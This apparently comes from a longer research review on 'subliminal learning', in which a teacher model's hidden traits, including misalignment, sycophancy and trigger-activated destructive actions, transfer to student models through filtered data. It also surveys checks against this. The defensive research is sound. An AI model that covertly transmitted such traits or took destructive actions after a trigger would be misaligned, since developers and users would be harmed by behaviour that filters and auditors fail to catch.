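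Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens from training. Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal in divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss removed most of the transfer. This result identifies where the signal is in the data, but does not explain how a few unexpected digits change a student model's favourite animal.

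Blank and colleagues offer an answer based on steering vectors. Each layer of a language model reads a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to it. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the residual stream to shift the model's behaviour. If h is the residual stream and x is a prompt, Blank and colleagues define one vector for the teacher and one for the student, each averaged over many prompts:

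v(teacher) = average of h(base; trait prompt, x) − h(base; neutral prompt, x)

v(student) = average of h(student; neutral prompt, x) − h(base; neutral prompt, x)

The teacher's vector captures how the instruction to love cats changes the model, and the student's vector captures the effect of fine-tuning. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, while a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment. Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was necessary and sufficient for the trait.

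| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes the numbers, keeping the trait prompt | The student acquires almost none of the trait |
| Add the teacher's vector to the base model, with no trait prompt, and train a student on the output | The student acquires the trait |
| Replace the student's movement along its vector with the base model's value | More than half of the trait disappears |
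| Add the student's vector to the base model, with no training | The base model shows the trait much more often |

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how well the teacher's vector could steer the base model towards naming the animal and how often a trained student named it. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the base model, and students didn't acquire those preferences. Students even learned random vectors, which had no visible effect on their behaviour.

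Other work gives the account some support. Zhao and Zhong compared several measures with the transfer they observed in twelve settings. The effect of adding the teacher's vector to an untrained student correlated with transfer at between 0.35 and 0.81. The correlations for a measure based on entangled tokens ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, though a better measure of entanglement might have correlated more strongly. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also produced subliminal data by steering the teacher, without a trait prompt.

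A steering vector explains only part of the preference for cats. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the student's vector didn't fully reproduce the preference, and removing it didn't fully erase the preference. The results were also less clear when Blank and colleagues trained for ten epochs instead of two.

Number frequencies alone can carry much of the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a teacher's completions. They then replaced every number in a neutral model's completions with one drawn at random at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Students trained on these lists still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. Cloud's and Schrodi's groups had found that shuffling the numbers removed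 most of the effect in larger models, so how much of the effect depends on frequencies seems to vary by model.

### The case that it is an artifact

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains an addition to them. The lower the rank of this addition, the fewer independent directions the weights can change in. Mid-training changes all the weights, so if subliminal learning happens only with LoRA, it is not a threat in mid-training.

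Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found little or no transfer at very low ranks, a peak at intermediate ranks and a decline at high ranks. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for the preference for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. They suggest that a student with enough capacity can learn the distribution of digits directly, while one with limited capacity may fit the digits by adopting the preference that produced them.

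The researchers also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt introduces the model as Qwen, and the students in the original Qwen experiments trained with it. The base model named wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. A student trained at rank 32 with the default prompt named them in 50.4 percent when tested with that prompt, but in only about 13 percent when tested without it. Students trained with a different prompt scored almost the same in that second test, so 13 percent is probably close to what a student without the trait would score.

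The contrast was even larger when Nief and colleagues trained the Qwen student with a prompt calling it ChatGPT. At rank 8, it named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 0.9 percent when tested with the Qwen prompt. They also found that switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect, while switching it on at every other token removed it. The student had apparently tied the preference to a word that appeared in every training example.

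Blank and colleagues independently support part of this objection. They found no transfer under full fine-tuning in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Olmo 3 7B. Steering vectors could still pass to the student, but more weakly and less consistently than with LoRA.

#### Replies to the objection

Feng (2026) disputes the dependence on LoRA in the LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*. Feng reports transfer at every rank and under full fine-tuning when the learning rate and amount of data suit the configuration. On this view, earlier experiments found no effect at some ranks because their training settings were unsuitable.

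Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they fully fine-tuned a Pythia model with 160 million parameters using plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Blank and colleagues had argued that language models need an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the update for each weight separately. They found that without one, a few very large gradients drown out the signal. Tang and colleagues found that plain gradient descent also works, but needs a much higher learning rate.

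Failing to find an effect at some settings doesn't show that no settings produce it, so these replies refute the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA, but not the weaker claim that it is fragile. Even with LoRA, groups using similar models get different results. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues did. Developers choose the learning rate for mid-training to improve benchmark scores, and nobody has shown whether the rates they usually choose fall in the range where traits transfer.

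The dependence on prompts is harder to apply to mid-training. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained and tested without a chat layout, a format closer to that of many mid-training documents. But Tang and colleagues did find transfer in base models trained on plain text, which they tested by having the models complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the". Nobody has checked whether a preference acquired this way would still appear after the model had learned to chat.

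### Teachers with a different base

Tang and colleagues also tested which parts of a shared history matter. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, filtered the teachers' number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences across many training settings. They counted a run as a success only if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows the success rate and the median gain in successful runs, measured against a matched control.

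| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
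| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so teacher and student don't need to share a base, though sharing one makes a large difference. The medians also exclude unsuccessful runs, which were the majority whenever teacher and student were different models. In Pythia, many of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would notice that damage.

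The OLMo rows suggest that sharing only the initial random weights matters little. After pretraining on different text, a pair of OLMo models with the same initial weights showed no more transfer than a pair with different initial weights. How much training the teacher and student share seems to matter most.

Experiments with numbers may also underestimate what prose can carry. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, used normal-looking text to transfer positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between model families. Tang and colleagues point out that natural language can carry more meaning between models than numbers can. A teacher that admires Reagan might choose slightly different examples and adjectives, which could remain after a filter has removed every mention of him, and a student from any family could learn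 from them. Reasoning traces are mostly prose, so this route may matter more for mid-training than the one that depends on shared weights.

#### Teachers from an earlier checkpoint

Teacher and student can also be checkpoints from a single pretraining run. Tang and colleagues tested every pairing of 13 checkpoints from the second half of Pythia's pretraining. Traits transferred strongly only when both teacher and student came from late in this range, and little transferred when both came from early in it.

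The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed at different points in training. In one Pythia model, the checkpoint at 85,000 steps was a fairly effective teacher for later checkpoints but a poor student. A formula that multiplied a teacher score by a student score, and corrected for how close the two checkpoints were, accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer between Pythia checkpoints. So if a checkpoint shows no transfer when trained on its own output, a developer can't conclude that it is safe as a teacher for a later one.

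Testing the teacher's preference directly isn't enough to predict how much of it the student will acquire, either. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents in which people loved bears. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's own preference about the same but greatly reduced how much of it the student acquired.

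### Misaligned teachers and mathematics

Preferences for animals are convenient to measure, but developers worry more about harmful behaviour. In May 2026, Askin and colleagues compared three ways to train a student on a misaligned teacher. They made the teachers by fine-tuning aligned models on harmful responses to one narrow kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. The students started from the same aligned models and trained on harmless prompts.

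In supervised fine-tuning, the student imitates the teacher's responses. In off-policy distillation, it trains on the same kind of responses but matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses and the teacher only scores the tokens. The table shows what share of responses from students based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were coherent but misaligned. The teachers averaged 83.3 percent and the original model 6.7 percent.

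| Training method | Broad harmless prompts | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Misalignment transferred even when the student wrote all the text itself. Removing the student's misaligned responses before each update discarded 15 to 20 percent of the samples but didn't change the final rate of misalignment. In these experiments, the teacher's scores carried the misalignment, so filtering the text couldn't stop it.

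Stored reasoning traces contain no such scores, so the supervised fine-tuning row is the relevant one for mid-training. Mathematics carried far less misalignment than the broad prompts, although the MATH set had more than six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues describe the data as a gate that controls how much misalignment gets through, and they say the teacher determines which kinds of request the misalignment affects.

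A rate of 25.6 percent is still almost four times the original model's. Some of the increase might come from training on mathematics itself, since other models lost some of their safety training that way. Training a student on MATH solutions from an aligned teacher would show how much. But Askin and colleagues found that aligned teachers restored alignment in misaligned students, including when the data was mathematics, which suggests that the teacher matters as well as the subject. All these runs used LoRA and a shared base model, so they show what can happen when conditions favour transfer.

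### How closely mid-training matches these conditions

Ettinger and colleagues name QwQ, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as the teachers for Olmo 3's traces, and all four have a different base from Olmo 3. The Qwen and DeepSeek models that wrote data for Nemotron also have a different base from Nemotron. The shared-base argument therefore doesn't apply to these pairs, and the evidence from number sequences suggests that any transfer between them would usually be weak. Weak hints in the wording of prose could still pass from teacher to student.

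A developer that uses its own models can come much closer to the laboratory setting. Suppose it turns a copy of its pretrained checkpoint into a reasoning model, has that model write traces, and then mid-trains the original checkpoint on them. The student starts exactly at θ₀, and the teacher is θ₀ plus a change, though probably a large one. The student is also at the end of its pretraining, which is when Pythia models were generally best at acquiring preferences. If the developer instead pretrains a new model from scratch and uses its own model from last year as the teacher, the two don't share a base.

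Microsoft's specialists and the single student they taught fit the shared-base condition if they all came from the same checkpoint, but this teaching took place after mid-training. Self-generated data also fits the condition. If the student writes its own traces and the developer adds nothing, however, d is zero and there is no trait to acquire. Any difference comes from what the developer adds, such as instructions in the prompt or a reward model that picks the best solutions. Most teachers in these experiments differed from their students only by a system prompt, which the finished dataset doesn't include.

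Mid-training also dilutes the teacher's signal. In most of these experiments, the students trained only on one teacher's output, whereas the largest collection of traces in Olmo 3's mix makes up less than 2 percent of the tokens. But the program-verifiable set alone has 158,000 documents, compared with the 10,000 examples typical of these experiments. Amjith and colleagues found that ten times as many number sequences had nearly seven times the effect on how a student represents images, but that was without other data mixed in. Whether the number of traces or their share of the data matters more is as uncertain here as it is for poisoning.

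Checking answers is unlikely to stop a student model from picking up a teacher's fondness for owls, because that trait has no obvious effect on whether the teacher solves an equation. Later training might remove the trait, unless its data comes from the same teacher. Askin and colleagues brought misaligned students close to their original state by training them on an aligned teacher's output.

No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning in a mid-training mix. Tang and colleagues come closest, because they used base models and pretraining checkpoints. But they trained most of their student models with LoRA, on number sequences or short continuations of web text rather than long solutions.

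Olmo 3's public checkpoints and problem generators would make a direct test possible. Researchers could give a copy of the pretrained model a known preference and have it solve the program-verifiable problems. They would need to teach the copy to solve such problems first, since a base model would get few right. They could then mix the correct solutions into microanneals in several proportions, training all the weights. Repeating the microanneals with solutions from an otherwise identical teacher without the preference would separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the mathematics.

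## Checks that look beyond the answer

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to choose precautions without knowing how large the risk is. They can examine the teacher before it writes anything, the traces before they enter the mix, and the student after a trial run. Researchers have tested some of these checks fairly well, but almost always on small fine-tuning runs.

### Before generation

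#### Testing the teacher

Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases passed on a preference despite strict filters. They suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model directly, but they tried neither.

A trait is usually much stronger in the teacher than in its student, so the teacher is easier to test. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used system prompts to make a Qwen model favor a particular animal. The model then named that animal in 98 percent of its answers, compared with 4 percent when the system prompt was empty. A few dozen questions would reveal a difference of that size. The weights were identical in both cases, so the test has to use the system prompt from the generation script. Without that prompt, a developer would see the 4 percent rate and miss the trait.

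Tests of the teacher miss traits that nobody thought to test for and traits that appear only after a trigger. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher trained to take destructive actions only after a certain phrase. In three runs, it took them in 18 to 64 percent of trials with the phrase and 6 to 12 percent of trials without it. Its students' rates changed by at most one percentage point. This is only mildly reassuring, because the teacher was destructive in only half of its training examples and the signal may have been weak. Amjith and colleagues cite other work in which backdoors did pass to students.

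#### Choosing a teacher with a different base

Transfer is most reliable when the teacher and student share a base model, so using a teacher from another family should reduce hidden transfer, though the teacher can still pass on anything expressed in its text. This mainly disadvantages developers that would otherwise use their own model as the teacher, since they control that model's weights and logs.

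Using a different base model also doesn't protect a student if the trait enters through data selection. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested Logit-Linear Selection, a method introduced by Aden-Ali and colleagues. They had a small OLMo 2 model score 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse responses. The score measured how much a system prompt demanding sycophancy increased the model's preference for the better response. The researchers then preference-tuned five students on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. All five, including four unrelated to the scoring model, became more sycophantic than when they trained on random pairs. Selecting pairs with a prompt describing an evil AI likewise made the students more misaligned.

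No model wrote new text for this dataset. The case resembles the earlier example of an acceptance rule that prefers correct traces with a certain habit, except that here the selected pairs look unrelated to the trait. The experiment used preference data, so it doesn't show that selecting among correct mathematics traces would work as well.

#### Logs and a second approval

A useful log would let someone else repeat the generation job. It would include a hash of the teacher's weights file, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the problems, the verifier's code and tests, the acceptance rule and the rejected traces. If the teacher is behind an API, the developer can record only its version name and the date in place of the hash.

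A second person could then approve the job before it starts. The reviewer would only have to check that the fingerprint matches that of the checkpoint that passed the teacher test, without needing to know how two checkpoints differ. This would catch both mistyped names and deliberate swaps. It wouldn't catch a trait that the teacher test missed, or help if the reviewer approves jobs without looking.

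Nobody appears to have measured how often such a procedure catches anything, but it requires little storage. If the verifier had rejected 40 percent of the original traces for all nine of Olmo 3's trace sets, the rejected text would take up about 22 gigabytes, at roughly four bytes per token.

### On the data

#### Reading the reasoning

People can read a random sample of traces. If 300 traces contain no example of a habit, its true rate is probably below 1 percent, because a sample of that size would miss a habit with a 1 percent rate only 5 percent of the time. Reading 300 traces at 250 words a minute takes about 15 hours if each is 1,000 tokens long and 150 hours if each is 10,000. In a set of 158,000 traces, a habit with a rate just under 1 percent would still appear in more than 1,500.

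A language model that reads everything should catch habits that the text states openly, such as an intention to pass a faulty test, but it does much worse on hidden traits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove destructive actions from a teacher's agent traces, then added a model as an auditor. The auditor correctly flagged five destructive examples that contained no keyword and kept three harmless ones, so it could evidently recognize destructive actions. In the filtered data, it found one bad trace out of 1,200. Removing that trace did not reduce transfer, which averaged 41.8 percent over three training runs afterward, compared with 35.5 percent before.

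In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), even a judge that knew what the attack was reduced its effect only marginally.

#### Comparing two teachers

A developer could give two teachers the same few thousand problems and compare how often each one apologises, moralises or mentions a country. This takes little compute because it needs only a sample, and it would reveal visible habits that only one teacher has. It would miss any habits they share, which matters because so many teachers come from a few companies.

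It would probably miss a hidden trait too. Gisler and colleagues compared the words in paraphrases by a dolphin-loving teacher with those in paraphrases by a neutral copy. One of the more suggestive differences was "wave", which appeared five times in one set and once in the other, and always fitted the sentence. The student trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases still acquired the preference.

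#### Rewriting the traces

Paraphrasing replaces much of the teacher's wording, but in *Phantom Transfer* it did little better than the informed judge. It also makes the paraphrasing model a second teacher. In the dolphin experiment, the preference came from the paraphrasing model, even though a judge discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness. A second judge rejected only about 2 percent of the rest.

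Those experiments used the same model as rewriter and student. A rewriter with a different base model from the student's would be safer, and it should go through the same tests as any other teacher. Rewriting also requires the developer to regenerate the whole dataset and rerun the verifier, which makes it one of the more compute-intensive checks on the data.

#### Recovering a trait from its dataset

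These checks mostly require someone to know what to look for. Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method called SALVE that does not. It searches for the system prompt s that would make a model most likely to produce the responses y to the questions x in the dataset:

L(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

Suppose that the teacher was the same model with a system prompt s*. The loss then splits into two parts:

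L(s) = L(s*) + average KL divergence between the model's outputs under s* and under s

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it can't be negative. So, given enough data, no prompt fits better than the real one.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

1. It puts 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt would go and adjusts them to fit the data, with the model's weights frozen.
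2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time, generating 64 candidates in each of 12 rounds and keeping the four that fit best.

SALVE named the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method of the same kind succeeded in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other methods never did. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts, such as one about being a strict solver of number puzzles. Its failure is further evidence that reading the data is not enough to identify the preference.

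When Hu and colleagues diluted the sequences with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which students began to prefer it. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had almost no effect on Llama students. Those students did acquire the preference when training either added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt or updated only the embedding matrix. A dataset that leaves one student unchanged may therefore still affect a student trained differently.

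SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its preference through a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the candidates included a text that named the animal, but the search selected another that fitted the numbers better. This is a problem for mid-training because a reasoning model's habits come mostly from its training. The recovered texts can also contain invented material, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data.

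The paper doesn't test reasoning traces. A single prompt describes only the most prominent features of a dataset, so for mathematics it might amount to little more than "reason carefully and check your work". The method also needs a model that can repeat its instructions, and base models entering mid-training can't do that reliably. A developer could use an instruction-tuned version of the same model instead.

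With these settings, SALVE scores 768 candidate texts on 256 examples each. For traces of 10,000 tokens, the scoring and the vector training would together take roughly a tenth as much compute as a standard microanneal on the same model.

### On the student

#### Adding traits to the trial runs

Developers that already run microanneals could add questions about traits to their benchmarks. For base models, they could use sentence completions, as Tang and colleagues did for animal preferences. Tang and colleagues also measured the probability of the animal's name after arithmetic and general knowledge prompts, where it would make no sense, to check that training hadn't made the name more likely everywhere.

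Test prompts should resemble the training data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, trained students on reasoning traces from animal-loving teachers, using GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions. The students rarely showed a preference for animals on the standard test questions, but the preference became stronger when the researchers added a request for step-by-step reasoning to the end. A developer who tested only with the standard questions could have missed it.

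For traits that require sampled answers, the number of samples depends on how small a change the developer wants to see. Suppose that a trait appears in a share p₁ of answers without the dataset and p₂ with it. With n answers from each model, a standard approximation is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the bracket is 0.0295 and the denominator is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300.

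| Rise in the trait | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |

Testing 100 traits this way would produce about five false alarms even if the dataset had no effect. With a threshold strict enough to make any false alarm unlikely, each model would need to give about 5,500 answers per trait instead of 2,300. At 100 tokens per answer, the whole test would take 110 million tokens across both models, about 1 percent of the tokens in a microanneal. The answers need to cover many different questions, because repeated answers to one question give less information.

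Log-probabilities can show changes that sampling misses. Amjith and colleagues found that students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite animal. Yet students of teachers that hated owls or crimson gave the hated option a log-probability 1.6 to 3.7 higher than the original model did. For comparison, a rise in probability from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.69. The measure works best for traits that a word or two can express, so it suits a preference for owls better than a willingness to cheat.

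#### Training with and without a source

Differences between training runs are harder to reduce than sampling error. When the agent researchers removed one trace out of 1,200, one student's rate rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent, which they attribute largely to chance. If runs on the same data vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent would take about four runs with the dataset and four without it, however many answers are sampled.

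If the control replaces the traces with web pages, any change could come from the mathematics in the traces. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better control for its GSM8K traces, which is to have the same model write the solutions without the preference. It also repeats each setup with three random seeds. For an external teacher, a developer could use another teacher's solutions to the same problems as the control.

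A microanneal is a fairly strict screen because the new dataset usually makes up half the text. A trait that appears there may be too weak to notice in the full mix. But a microanneal could miss effects that emerge only after SFT, so a developer would need to fine-tune some of the trial models and test them again.

#### Reading the weights

Amjith and colleagues also identify traits from the weights, without asking the student anything. Their "weight lens" compares the change in the weights, ΔW, with a direction d(w) that represents each word w in the original model:

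score(w) = Σ |d(w)ᵀΔW|²

The sum runs over the matrices that write to the residual stream in nine of the later layers. A high score means training changed the model's output along that word's direction.

Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. Most of the six misses were trivial, such as ranking "kitten" first for a student of a cat-loving teacher. The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student without a trait, so the researchers also compared the scores with those of ten students of a neutral teacher. The highest scores perfectly separated students with a trait from neutral ones.

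The lens did much worse when teachers hated something. The hated thing was not in the top ten for any of the 19 students of such teachers, and words like "coward" appeared there instead. A modified version that removed the top word and searched again found the hated thing for ten of the students.

All of these results come from LoRA updates, though the formula also works on the difference between two full checkpoints. The lens worked for most students even at rank 256, where the update is far less constrained than at rank 8. But Amjith and colleagues report no lens results for the two students they fully fine-tuned, although those students had acquired the preference for cats. In mid-training, ΔW would also contain everything the model learned from 100 billion tokens, so the top words might well be about mathematics or code. Subtracting a run trained without the suspect dataset would remove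 some of this unrelated learning. Comparing the two Olmo 3 runs that differed only in their random seed could show how much noise remains.

Egan and colleagues propose STIFLE, a method for separating a trait from skills. It needs several datasets from one teacher and trains a copy of the student on each. They reason that the trait changes the weights by a similar amount every time, while a skill's effect varies with the task. STIFLE therefore weights each direction by its average change divided by its variance.

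For example, suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along a trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The average is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, and the variance is 0.02 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill. The skill's average is six times as large, but dividing each average by its variance makes the trait dominate, with 50 against about 0.6 for the skill.

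The researchers used ten tasks, including the two with reasoning traces. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. In every task where they measured performance, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the preference without harming performance. Pushing the weights far in the opposite direction made the model bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could discover a trait without guessing it first.

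Microanneals already produce the weight changes that STIFLE needs, but half of each run is the same kind of web text. The most consistent change across runs might therefore be what the model learned from web pages, unless the developer first subtracts the control run's weight change. The theory also requires at least two more datasets than there are shared skills. Olmo 3 has three trace sets from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, enough for only one shared skill.

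Egan and colleagues tested one Qwen model with LoRA at rank 8 and gave the teacher the same system prompt for every task. They didn't test traits that appear only under a trigger. STIFLE also returns a direction every time, and with real traces that direction could reflect a harmless formatting habit.

### How much checking is worthwhile

The main argument against heavy checking is the compute it requires. Testing one dataset for small changes takes eight microanneals of 10 billion tokens each. The total of 80 billion tokens is nearly as much as Olmo 3's entire mid-training stage. Datasets could share the four control runs, but each would still need four runs of its own. For the 32-billion-parameter model, removing each of Olmo 3's nine trace sets in turn from the full mix would take about two weeks, even with only one run per set.

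Heavy filtering can also discard most of the data, as with the safety traces discussed earlier, or make it less varied. A judge that rejects odd-looking traces would probably remove unusual but valid approaches.

The evidence that the hidden channel works in mid-training is also weak, and Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too unstable to transmit behaviour reliably. A developer could reasonably use its compute on problems it has observed instead.

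These are good arguments against testing every dataset with repeated training runs, but they hardly apply to logs and teacher tests, which take little work and leave the traces unchanged. Both are useful even if subliminal learning never happens in mid-training, because they can catch a wrong checkpoint, a forgotten system prompt or a teacher that inserts political remarks. A developer can't reconstruct a missing log later. If someone shows that traits transfer at this stage, developers with logs could find out which of their models were trained on traces from the teacher in question.

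The more demanding tests make the most sense for a developer whose teacher and student share a base model. Such a developer usually owns both, so it can also produce the best control, which is a set of traces from the same teacher without the suspected trait.
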